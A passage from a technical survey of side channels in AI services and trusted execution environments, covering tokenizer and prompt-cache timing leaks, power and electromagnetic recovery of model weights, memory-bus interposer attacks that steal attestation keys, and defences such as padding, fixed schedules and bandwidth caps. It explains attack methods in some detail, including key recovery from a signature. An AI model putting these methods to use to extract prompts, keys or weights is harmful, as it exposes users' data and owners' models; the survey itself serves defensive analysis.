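The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that don't end up as tokens, so the researchers used another language model to pick out the questions from the raw results. They didn't need that step to find the personal details. Even with the monitoring, tokenizing a question took an average of 62 ms for Llama 3.2 and 346 ms for Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice.

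This attack works on current server processors, unlike the cache attacks on personal computers. But the protected machine had a single core and ran a test program built for the experiment, with the models on the main processor. The researchers expect the attack to work when the model runs on a GPU, because tokenization normally stays on the main processor. Prompts would probably be harder to recover from a service that tokenizes several at once, but the researchers didn't test one. The attacker also needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public even if the weights are not.

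Hornetz and colleagues then tested a lookup table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses for every token. It was 53 to 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds, far less than the model takes to answer a short prompt.

Their result partly supports the vendors' reply. Intel says in its *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent such attacks by following its guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known behaviour outside its threat model and also advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Finding all such accesses is difficult. Someone who moves existing software into a protected machine has to check its tokenizer, its other libraries and any code that handles text, and Hornetz and colleagues say that developers lack practical tools for this.

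Other parts of a language-model service may leak in the same way. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody has systematically studied side channels from attention, the KV cache or speculative decoding inside TEEs.

Blocking pages also causes many extra interruptions, so software inside the protected machine could watch for an unusual number of them as a sign of the operator's monitoring. Another of the paper's techniques, MWAIT-Probe, avoids these interruptions but is less accurate. In a test on an old implementation of the AES cipher, it succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time after 5,000 encryptions for each value tested, while the page-blocking method succeeded every time after 100.

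Intel could remove some of these leaks by letting customers turn off the page-blocking function, which many of them don't need. AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to a similar study of its processors, also places side channels outside the threat model, but it points to newer AMD features that hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the operator.

### Power and electromagnetic emissions

The changing current in a chip produces electromagnetic signals. An attacker can measure these signals, or the chip's power draw, without running software on the machine.

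A neural network's architecture is the easiest part to recover, because different kinds of layer put different loads on the chip. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. A classifier estimated the type, size and order of the layers from the signal during a single query, and an optimisation step then found a combination in which the layers fitted together. The attacker had to know the size of the input but not its contents.

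Weights are much harder to recover, because the attacker has to distinguish small differences between numbers. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights and biases (constants the network adds to its sums) from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. It used correlation analysis, a method first developed for extracting encryption keys. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates the results the chip would get from many known inputs and predicts the signal each result would cause. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably correct. If the correlation is weak, halving it roughly quadruples the number of measurements the attacker needs.

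Recovering billions of weights one by one would take a very large number of measurements, even if each weight were easy to recover. *Kraken* (2026) argues that an attacker often needs only some of them. That could be true when a company has adapted a public model by changing a small part of it. *Kraken* also reports detecting signals in the far field, beyond the immediate surroundings of the chip, from an RTX 4090 running a language model. This was a proof of concept on a consumer graphics card, and detecting a signal falls far short of recovering a model.

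None of the three studies extracted a large language model's weights from a data-centre GPU. A server that processes many customers' requests together, surrounded by similar machines, would probably produce a signal much harder to interpret than that of a single device on a bench. Its weights are safer from a nearby sensor than those in a robot or camera that an attacker can buy and take apart.

### Tapping the memory of a protected machine

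An attacker with physical access to a server can also record the encrypted data passing to and from a memory module by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the module and its socket. In 2025, researchers used interposers in three attacks on protected machines.

| Attack | Target | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on older Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Records encrypted data |
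| Battering RAM | SGX on the same generation of servers | Redirects memory addresses to read and change protected data |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer servers with DDR5 memory | Records encrypted data |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the WireTap attack used equipment costing under $1,000 and produced a usable signing key in under 45 minutes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

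WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic memory encryption these servers use. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker who can work out some of the data can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key behind Intel's attestation reports. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, *k*, which the signing code processes a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches an entry from a table that it has just filled with predictable values. By matching the encrypted entries, the researchers recovered *k* from a single signing operation. The private key *d* then follows from the standard formula for this kind of signature:

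d = (s × k − h) / r  (mod n)

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *h* is a hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who has the signature and learns *k* can therefore calculate the key.

The attack requires control of the machine's software as well as its hardware. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also forced the processor to keep fetching that data from memory instead of from its caches. The attack is therefore feasible for a dishonest operator, but probably not for a thief with a few minutes in a server room.

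### What a stolen attestation key allows

With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report stating that any software they chose was running inside TDX when it was running on an unprotected computer. The key doesn't let an attacker read other people's protected machines.

A dishonest operator of an AI service could therefore pass a customer's check and then read every prompt. If a model's owner releases the decryption key for the weights to any machine that passes attestation, the operator could get the whole model at once, even if a side channel would leak it only slowly.

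The researchers showed that GPU protection can fail in the same way. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application without any protection while passing the checks for both the processor and the GPU. The attack worked because the checks didn't establish that the attested GPU was in the machine presenting the attestation, so the researchers didn't need to break the GPU itself.

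An attacker can also use an interposer to extract secrets directly from a protected machine. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though that code avoids leaking them through timing. The feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software did not stop a device on the memory bus from observing it. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, so keys may not be the only target.

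### Which attacks the vendors exclude

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and states that the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' report, according to the security news site Cybersecurity Help.

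Intel had set out this limit in 2021, and it gave the technical reason in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM. It said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeons gives additional protection against the address redirection in Battering RAM, but it doesn't make the encryption less predictable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

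The vendors sometimes fix problems outside their stated threat models. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announces updates against an attack that requires physical access and describes them as an extra layer of defense. Attackers can also forge attestation reports using methods that the threat models cover. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which a cloud operator alters the motherboard's start-up software on an AMD server to read protected memory and forge reports. AMD's threat model already treats that software as untrusted.

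Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the vendors' defense that physical attacks are out of scope, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to withstand. His objection is strongest when the customer wants protection from whoever owns the machine. The exclusion matters less to a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings and worries mainly about hackers or a compromised operating system.

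Some services now also check where a machine is. Intel notes that a platform's owner can use its certificates to show which machines it controls, so customers can accept only machines in buildings they trust. This blocks an attestation report signed with a key from a server elsewhere, but customers must again trust the building's operator. For the AI models whose theft would be most dangerous, a RAND report summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic calls for TEEs that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current server products do not promise that protection.

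## Why closing a side channel is so costly

Most leaks described so far have a known fix. A provider can turn off streaming, give each customer a separate cache, and run only one program at a time on each processor core. These fixes usually make the service slower or more expensive, because they remove a feature that saved time or money. Designers therefore prefer to keep the feature and hide its effects.

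### A visible benefit is also a signal

A shared cache saves work for some requests and not others. If a customer can tell that a reply came sooner because somebody else had sent the same text, the customer has learned that somebody else sent it. Sun and Xiao turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose *k* other accounts use a text, and no attacker's advantage in detecting whether any one account used it exceeds ε. Then the average benefit that a customer gets from those accounts' copies is at most

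R × k × ε

where *R* is the range of the benefit, for instance the longest wait that counts.

If a provider limits the advantage ε to 0.001 and counts any wait above two seconds as two seconds, then under the theorem a customer can save at most 2 ms on average when one other account uses the same text. A cache hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 ms on the researchers' test machine, so at least 34 other accounts would have to use the text before a customer could get the full saving. If ε is zero, customers save no time from one another's text.

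The proof treats the customer as the attacker. It starts with all *k* other accounts using the text, then replaces the text with random text in one account's requests at a time. Each replacement is the two-world test with that account as the victim, so it changes what the customer sees by at most ε. After *k* replacements, no other account uses the text and the benefit is gone, but what the customer sees has changed by at most *k*ε in total.

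The theorem assumes that the customer stays within the rate limits for which the provider promises security. It also assumes that the other accounts' behaviour doesn't reveal the text, for example through follow-up questions that depend on the answer. Real users routinely ask such questions, but that leak would exist even with separate caches. The limit holds however the provider uses what it knows about its customers, so the provider can't escape it by identifying suspicious accounts. Sun and Xiao leave open whether the provider could safely give the benefit only to customers above the rate limits.

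The limit is strict for text that few accounts share and loose for popular text. One proposal, borrowed from file storage, tries to use this difference by sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. But an attacker with enough accounts can send the text until the service starts sharing it. If the attacker also knows when the victim will send it, they can detect the victim's cache hit.

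Much shared text has few users. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, studied stored results that more than one session (a conversation or task) had used. In seven of the 13 workloads where they could identify individual blocks, blocks used by at most five sessions took up 71 to 91 per cent of the memory for these shared results. The strict end of the limit would apply to those blocks, although popular blocks may account for more of the cache hits.

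### The price of hiding a hit exactly

A provider could give up on faster replies and keep the saving for itself. Sun and Xiao describe a way to do this with no leakage:

1. A simulated copy of the scheduler receives the same requests but treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss.
2. The real engine processes the same batches as the copy, skips the work it can take from the cache, and waits.
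3. Each step lasts for a fixed time, set in advance, that is long enough for the work without those hits.
4. The service releases every token, bill and error message at the time set by the copy.

The copy receives no information about the hits, so its timetable can't reveal them. The proof covers a single running copy of the model and requires exact timers. It also requires each request's answer to be independent of the other requests in its batch. The tested version of vLLM does not guarantee this.

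Customers get no faster service from this arrangement, but the provider saves energy while the graphics processor is idle. The provider has to lock the processor's clock speed, however, because the processor would otherwise run faster after being idle and reveal the hit.

Waiting also requires a safety margin, because the provider knows only approximately how long the skipped work would have taken. It has to add this margin to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not it does. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 ms once, but each of these steps adds another margin. In Sun and Xiao's illustration, where every step might contain a hit, the margins used up that saving within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider could predict the length of a step.

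Small errors in the timers can also leak information. The researchers ran a model's main calculations in steps with fixed deadlines. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no margin and 0.55 with a 2 per cent margin, and they detected no leak with a 5 per cent margin. When they repeated the experiment, margins of 3, 5 and 7 per cent still left an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57. The release timer overshot by slightly different amounts after idle time, and an average difference of about 10 millionths of a second was enough to reveal the hit.

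Weaker hiding can also add more delay than sharing a cache saves. Sun and Xiao used a machine with no other traffic to test a scheme that releases replies on a predicted schedule. It kept the advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but replies to cached text arrived 10 to 12 ms later on average than with separate caches.

### Noise and repeated measurement

Adding random delays is easier than following an exact timetable, but it leaves the average difference in place. If a secret changes the average response time by *d*, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an attacker who averages *n* independent readings has an advantage of

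2Φ(d√n / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep the advantage at 0.1, the noise must be about 4 times the difference for one reading, 40 times for 100 readings and 400 times for 10,000. Doubling the noise makes the attacker take four times as many readings, but it affects every honest customer's replies.

An attacker can sometimes learn more from the fastest of several replies than from their average. A service can delay a reply but can't send it before it is ready, so the fastest reply has the least noise. With exponential delays, a common choice in which short delays are more likely than long ones, the fastest of *k* replies has on average only 1/*k* of the usual delay. Sun and Xiao calculate that if an attacker compares the fastest of eight replies before a probe with the fastest of eight after it, the service can limit the attacker's advantage to 0.1 only with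 an average delay at least 38 times the shift it is meant to hide.

Noise helps more when the attacker can't repeat the measurement. An eavesdropper can't make a user have the same conversation again, and one cache probe often interferes with the next. But an attacker can still get many readings from one opportunity. A single streamed answer may have hundreds of messages, and a cache prober can time many requests around one probe.

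A designer can also make averaging less useful to an attacker by choosing a random value once and reusing it. If a service adds a fresh delay each time it handles the same secret, the attacker can average the delays out, but a fixed delay stays mixed with the signal however many measurements they take. Reusing a value fails if the attacker can learn it, for instance by measuring something they already know. Sun and Xiao's calculations cover only delays that are independent of one another, so they don't show how well a service could protect itself by shifting many replies by the same random amount.

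### Padding and the coarse features of traffic

Padding can hide the size of each packet without hiding how much data a connection carries in total. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine ways of disguising encrypted web traffic. An earlier study had found that padding every packet to the maximum size cut one attack's accuracy from 98 to 7 per cent. That attack relied on packet lengths, so Dyer and colleagues tried other attacks.

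The table shows how often two classifiers identified which of 128 web pages a user had visited. Random guessing would be right 0.7 per cent of the time. The first classifier used many features, including packet sizes and order. The second used only the total time, the total data in each direction, and the size of each burst of data.

| Defense | Extra data | Many features | Coarse features only |
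|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| Sizes rounded up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3.4% | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Fresh random padding for each packet | 7.1% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| One random amount for the whole session | 7.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Every packet padded to the maximum size | 58.1% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Packet sizes imitate another page's | 66.5% | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Padding every packet to the maximum size still left the number of packets visible. Even a classifier that used only the total data in each direction was right 41 per cent of the time against the most effective defense. Choosing one random padding amount for the whole session added as much data as choosing a new amount for each packet, but it worked slightly better because the randomness didn't average out.

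To hide a page's total size, a defense has to make small pages look as large as big ones. Suppose a user is equally likely to visit pages of 1, 2 and 9 megabytes. Padding all three to 9 megabytes more than doubles the average traffic, but an observer who sees only the size can then guess the right page just one-third of the time. If the defense pads only the smallest page, to 2 megabytes, traffic rises by about 8 per cent and the observer can guess correctly two-thirds of the time.

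Dyer and colleagues also tested a deliberately wasteful defense called BuFLO, which sends packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals for a set minimum time. The attack's accuracy fell to 5 per cent only when BuFLO added more than 400 per cent to the traffic. When BuFLO stopped too early to hide the total transmission time and amount of data, accuracy was 27 per cent.

Some of that overhead came from BuFLO's design. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, proved a lower bound on the extra data any defense must send to reach a given level of security. They also measured defenses against an ideal attacker, who can tell two websites apart unless their traffic is identical. The last column below is calculated from their results for 800 websites.

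| Defense | Extra data | Ideal attacker's success rate | Proven minimum for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor's defense at the time | 25% | 77.5% | 0.05% |
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Tamaraw, cheaper setting | 199% | 3.4% | 6% |
| Tamaraw, stronger setting | 687% | 0.4% | 100% |

Tamaraw, Cai and colleagues' improved version of BuFLO, gave much better protection than BuFLO for the same amount of extra data. The theoretical minimum for Tamaraw's lower-data setting is only 6 per cent extra data, so better designs might add far less, although nobody has shown that a practical defense can reach that minimum. Any design that limits an ideal attacker to a success rate of 0.4 per cent would at least double the traffic.

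All these tests favoured the attacker, who knew the list of possible websites and where each visit began and ended. Cai and colleagues found that even an ideal attacker would raise many false alarms when users could visit any site on the web.

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove a more general result. If two kinds of activity produce different traffic, the information that leaks is at least

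(1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)² bits

Here Δ is the difference between the two activities in some feature of the traffic, *C* is how much the system distorts the traffic on average, *L* is how sensitive the feature is to distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that remains visible to the observer. The result holds only while *C* is less than Δ/2*L*, a limit that Liu and colleagues justify by the need for efficiency. The theorem doesn't cover defenses that distort traffic more than this, so leakage is inevitable only for services that won't accept that much distortion. The guaranteed leak may also be too small for the observer to use.

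Bandwidth should be less of a problem for chatbots than for websites, because text is small. Sending one 200-byte packet every 50 ms for a minute takes 240 kilobytes, about as much as the median web page in one of Dyer and colleagues' datasets. Choosing the packet rate is harder, because a slow rate delays the text and loses the speed gained from speculative decoding, while a fast rate sends mostly dummy packets. Answers that take longer than a minute would still stand out.

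### Defenses that open new channels

A cache hit can leak through several channels, so closing one may leave the others open. Sun and Xiao list four: the reply to the request that got the hit, the timing of requests behind it, changes in shared memory, and changes in the hardware's speed. They don't claim the list is complete.

A defense can create a new side channel if its own behaviour depends on the secret. Sun and Xiao read the flags set by one defense, CacheSolidarity, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. With CacheSolidarity switched off, the same methods had an advantage of at most 0.1, so the flags had created the leak.

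A filter that refuses a request because it would hit the cache has the same problem, since a prober can infer from the refusal that the text is there. Storing one copy for two customers to save memory can also leak information. The cache then has more room and keeps other text for longer, so a prober may detect the sharing by checking whether their own text is still there.

In Sun and Xiao's experiment with fixed deadlines, leaving the processor idle to hide a hit created a new leak. When they released results as soon as each step finished, the five steps after the idle period ran about 45 ms faster, which revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.98.

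### Leaks built into hardware

A provider can change its scheduler or padding with a software update, but it can't redesign chips it has already bought. On existing processors, Intel cannot change the memory encryption that exposed its attestation keys. To encrypt the same data differently each time, the processor would have to store and fetch a changing value for every block of memory. Predictable encryption avoids this work but, like the other optimisations, leaks information.

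Owners of existing machines can sometimes switch off the feature that leaks, for example by running one thread per core, but they lose the speed it provided. Leaks that don't come from sharing hardware, such as leftover data in a graphics processor's local memory, are easier to fix.

### Channels that closed at an acceptable cost

Cryptographers have dealt with timing leaks for longer than AI companies have. According to Liu and colleagues, Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could recover keys by timing encryption operations. Programmers responded with constant-time code, in which secrets don't affect which instructions the program runs, which memory addresses it reads, or how long any instruction takes. Its running time can still vary with public information, such as the length of a message.

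Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. An attacker who can measure how far the check got needs at most 256 guesses for each byte, or 4,096 in total, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. A constant-time version compares all 16 bytes, combines the differences, and checks once at the end whether there were any. This adds at most 15 comparisons, so closing the channel takes almost no extra computation.

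Constant-time code is practical here because the secret is small and easy to identify, and the program does little extra work to process every value the same way. The same approach can work for small parts of an AI service, such as the token lookup that Hornetz and colleagues protected.

Closing a side channel across a whole model could require much more computation. One mixture-of-experts model that Sun and Xiao tested uses 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion parameters for each token. Running every expert on every token would hide which experts the text needed, but would take roughly six and a half times as much arithmetic.

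Constant-time code also protects only against the observations its authors planned for, so OpenSSL's did not stop the researchers who tapped a server's memory.

Per-account salting closes the prompt-cache channel with little loss of caching if different customers rarely send the same text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic from one of Alibaba's clusters in December 2024 and February 2025. With unlimited storage, 62 per cent of the blocks in consumer traffic and 54 per cent in business traffic could have come from the cache. Customers' hits were mostly on their own earlier text and rarely on each other's, so salting would lose few cache hits on traffic like this.

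AI agents may also lose little when accounts are kept separate, because they keep reusing their own growing record of a task. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports that in one research workload, 51.9 per cent of calls to the model could reuse at least 95 per cent of their context. Much of that reuse was within a session, so separating accounts would not prevent it.

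Separating users hurts performance more with other traffic. Pennas and colleagues report that CacheSolidarity allowed up to 70 per cent more cache reuse and up to 30 per cent lower latency than separating every user. Those maximums include results from tests in which many users sent the same text.

Dividing a cache more finely prevents more reuse. In the Alibaba business traffic, 97 per cent of cache hits came from requests that weren't part of a longer conversation. Many reused the same customer's standing instructions. A salt for each account would preserve those hits, but a salt for each conversation would lose nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between two workloads that could each reuse more than 70 per cent of their text. Most of the reuse in ordinary chat was within a conversation, but in a system that looked up documents, most was between sessions.

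## Limiting how much a channel can carry

A provider that can't practically close a channel can try to limit how much information it carries. The designer accepts some leakage and proves an upper bound on its rate or total amount. Computer scientists call this goal bounded leakage. The bound must hold for the best encoding a sender inside the system could choose, so it also covers ordinary side channels, whose victims aren't trying to send anything.

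The simplest proofs bound leakage by the number of different observations an attacker could make. If a system can produce at most *M* distinguishable observations, an attacker learns at most log₂ *M* bits, and their chance of guessing the secret in one try rises by a factor of at most *M*. With 64 possible observations, the limit is 6 bits, so an attacker guessing a random 256-bit key would still have at most one chance in 2²⁵⁰ of being right. But that limit gives no protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether a customer sent a particular contract, because the answer is a single bit.

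### Signal and noise

Radio waves, vibrations and other physical signals vary continuously, so a designer can't simply count the possible observations. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity instead:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency range the signal can use, in hertz, and *S* and *N* are the signal power and noise power at the receiver. The theorem assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is spread evenly over those frequencies.

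A defender can reduce *B* with a filter, reduce *S* with shielding, or increase *N* by adding noise. Shielding that lets through a fraction *a* of the signal's power changes *S/N* to *aS/N*, so weakening the signal a hundredfold has the same effect as making the noise a hundred times stronger. The table shows the capacity of a channel one megahertz wide.

| Signal power compared with noise | Decibels | Capacity |
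|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times stronger | +30 | 10 megabits per second |
| Equal | 0 | 1 megabit per second |
| 100 times weaker | −20 | 14 kilobits per second |
| 10,000 times weaker | −40 | 144 bits per second |
| 1,000,000 times weaker | −60 | 1.4 bits per second |

The first thousandfold cut in a strong signal reduces the channel's capacity only tenfold. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, each further hundredfold cut reduces capacity roughly a hundredfold. Light shielding therefore has little effect on a strong signal. Adding shielding is much more effective once the signal is below the noise, though it never reduces capacity to zero.

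The AI research institute MIRI applied the formula to data centres that might try to evade an international agreement. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) calculates that limiting a channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second requires the signal to be 62 decibels below the noise, or about 1.4 million times weaker. Metal enclosures and jammers could each provide part of that difference.

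The attacker must not be able to predict the added noise, because a receiver that knows the noise can subtract it. MIRI cites ordinary radios that weakened a known noise signal by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000. If an attacker could weaken a jammer's noise by the same factor, the ceiling would rise from 1 kilobit per second to about 8 megabits per second.

Some channels are slow enough to need no defense of this kind. Heat changes slowly, so a thermal channel might have a bandwidth of only 0.1 hertz. Even with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, it would carry about one bit per second. MIRI does not address thermal channels for this reason, although that rate would leak a 256-bit key in about four minutes.

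### Fixed times and a few sizes

Software can cap a timing or size channel by releasing its output on a fixed schedule:

1. The program puts its output in a buffer instead of sending it.
2. At each tick of a clock, a separate component sends one packet of a fixed size.
3. If the buffer holds too much for one packet, the rest waits. If it holds too little, the component adds padding.
4. If the buffer is empty, the component sends an encrypted dummy packet.

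Without dummy packets, an observer sees either a packet or a gap at each tick, which can convey at most one bit, so ten ticks per second could convey at most 10 bits per second. With dummy packets, every tick looks the same, and only the start and end of the session can carry information.

A service can also sort whole answers into a few classes by time and size. Suppose a chatbot sends each answer in one piece after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds, padded to one of nine sizes from 256 bytes to 64 kilobytes. There are 63 combinations of time and size, so together they can reveal at most just under 6 bits per answer. The wait at most doubles for answers that take over a second, and the size at most doubles for those over 256 bytes. Twenty answers could still reveal about 120 bits. Users also lose streaming, because each answer arrives all at once.

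Rounding the size of each packet in a stream is a much weaker limit. If an answer is sent in 400 packets and each can be one of two sizes, the sizes alone could carry 400 bits. This helps explain why rounding packets to multiples of 128 bytes barely affected the website attacks that Dyer and colleagues tested.

### Fuzzy time

A receiver on the same machine needs a clock to detect a timing signal. *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (Hu, 1991) describes how to make every available clock less accurate. Hu developed the method for a secure VAX operating system that let several isolated virtual machines share the same hardware.

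With fuzzy time, the operating system delivers timer signals at random intervals instead of regular ones, so a program can't use them to time a short event. A program could also use a disk as a clock by starting an operation that takes a known time and waiting for it to finish, so the system adds random delays to the notices that tell a program when such operations start and finish.

With random errors in its clock, the receiver can't distinguish a delay caused by another program from a clock error, so the sender has to make each signal longer or repeat it. When the errors are much larger than the signal, doubling their size cuts the channel's capacity to about a quarter, because noise power in the Shannon–Hartley formula grows with the square of the errors' size.

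An active prober on the internet has their own clock, which the provider can't make less precise. The provider can only delay replies, which has the drawbacks already described. Even on a single machine, a program can make a clock by running a second thread that only counts.

### Predictive mitigation

A fixed schedule works well only if its designer knows roughly how long the work will take. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels*, let the schedule change while limiting how much the changes can reveal. A simple version works as follows:

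1. The mitigator, a component between the program and the outside world, predicts that one output will be ready in every interval of a set length.
2. While the predictions are right, it releases the outputs exactly on schedule. The observer already knows the schedule, so the release times tell them nothing.
3. If no output is ready at a scheduled time, the observer sees the gap. The mitigator then doubles the interval and starts a new schedule.

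Only the misses carry information, and doubling makes them rare. Let *T* be the running time, measured in initial intervals. The first miss takes at least one interval, the second at least two more, and the third at least four more. So *N* misses take at least 2ᴺ − 1 intervals, and *N* can't exceed log₂(T + 1). Each miss either happens at one of at most *T* moments or doesn't happen at all, which gives at most (T + 1)ᴺ possible histories. Taking the logarithm gives a ceiling on the total leakage:

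leakage ≤ (log₂(T + 1))² bits

If the first interval is 100 ms, the ceiling is about 389 bits after a day and 797 bits after a year. Without the mitigator, a sender who could pass one bit every 100 ms would leak 864,000 bits in a day.

However, the ceiling passes 256 bits in less than two hours, so it doesn't rule out leaking an encryption key. This simple version also becomes slow, with outputs 102 seconds apart after ten misses. Askarov, Zhang and Myers describe a general class of mitigators that lets a designer accept more leakage in exchange for better performance.

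A service that receives no requests produces no output, which the simple version would count as a miss. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels in Interactive Systems* (2011), the same researchers based predictions on public information, such as the arrival of a request, so that quiet periods don't slow the schedule.

### Regular traffic around a confidential workload

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed schedule to contain software that a customer doesn't trust. Training a language model uses many drivers and libraries that change often, and any of them might contain code that leaks the customer's data. Even when the traffic is encrypted, such code could pass data to someone watching the network by varying the traffic's timing.

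Lee and colleagues consider leaks between programs sharing a processor too numerous to eliminate. They write that the VAX system's efforts against hardware channels only partly succeeded. IOValve instead gives the customer whole machines and controls the single network connection out of each. The control software runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory.

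The host computer places outgoing data in its own memory. The DPU copies the data into memory that the host can't reach and encrypts it. It then sends the data in fixed-size messages at fixed intervals, adding padding or dummy messages when necessary. The host can't open its own connections or change the schedule. At the other end, a second DPU discards the dummy messages and passes on the rest.

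Copying the data first matters because a program can slow a network card by overloading the memory the card reads from. When the card read from the host's memory, overloading that memory increased the average delay from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. When it read from the DPU's memory, the delay rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

A small channel may remain. Lee and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as the prompt-cache audit did, to compare delays with and without the overload. The gap it measures fell from 1 to 0.069 for memory, and from 0.997 to 0.09 for a similar attack on the connection between the host and the DPU. They interpret these results as evidence that IOValve is robust. But with 1,000 independent measurements in each group, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.09 less than once in 1,000 tests. The full system should hide the difference better, since this test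 left out the fixed schedule.

The cost was small for batch work.

| Workload | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | 2.1 to 4.1% more time |
| Batch inference at the most efficient batch size | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
| Batch inference at other batch sizes | 0.2 to 8.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Training and fine-tuning a molecular simulation model | 3.4 to 5.1% more time |

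Messages took 1.8 to 2.8 times as long to arrive, but the overall slowdown was much smaller because the machines spent most of their time computing. The tests used only two machines, each with one older graphics processor, and the inference test ran without a KV cache. Faster processors and ordinary caching would leave less computing time to mask the network delay, so the overhead could be higher in a modern service.

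This method suits batch jobs because the machines exchange data in regular, similar-sized blocks and nobody is waiting for each word. Lee and colleagues describe IOValve as less suitable for chatbots, because the lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict and the fixed-size messages would have to be large enough for long ones. Most of that capacity would go unused while a user read or typed.

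Allowing several message sizes would reduce the waste but reopen the channel. With four sizes, each message could carry two bits, so at 10,000 messages a second the sizes could leak 20 kilobits per second. IOValve also relies on the cloud provider's hardware and physical security, so it does not protect against an operator who taps the memory.

### Limits on the traffic leaving a model's home

An AI company can also cap the total amount of data leaving the machines that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that a thief needs either a fast connection or a long time. Anthropic described "preliminary" limits of this kind in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and presented them as more experimental than its other controls. The company expected eventually to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had already compromised many of its systems would find it very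 difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

The limits also help detect suspicious traffic. Anthropic said in its announcement that its security systems can block such traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, and that setting the limits had forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the controls make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It said its protections don't cover nation-state attackers with new attack methods, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. A security blogger's summary of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), still lists the bandwidth limits among ten controls. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the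 limits have important exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits don't give a rate.

A company can't set the cap below its legitimate traffic. MIRI estimates that a group of server racks answering customers needs a connection of several gigabits per second. At 5 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy out a two-terabyte model in 53 minutes. A cap at that level would give little protection unless the company also checked what was being sent or noticed the extra traffic quickly.

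A company could set a much lower cap on outbound traffic from machines that serve only its own researchers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on outbound traffic from isolated areas holding the weights, with larger transfers made on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible, because the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly.

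### Why short secrets still escape

Suppose a defender limits all the channels out of a facility to a combined 5 kilobits per second. The table shows how long each secret would take to leak at that rate, and the cap at which leaking it would take a year.

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second | Cap that would make it take a year |
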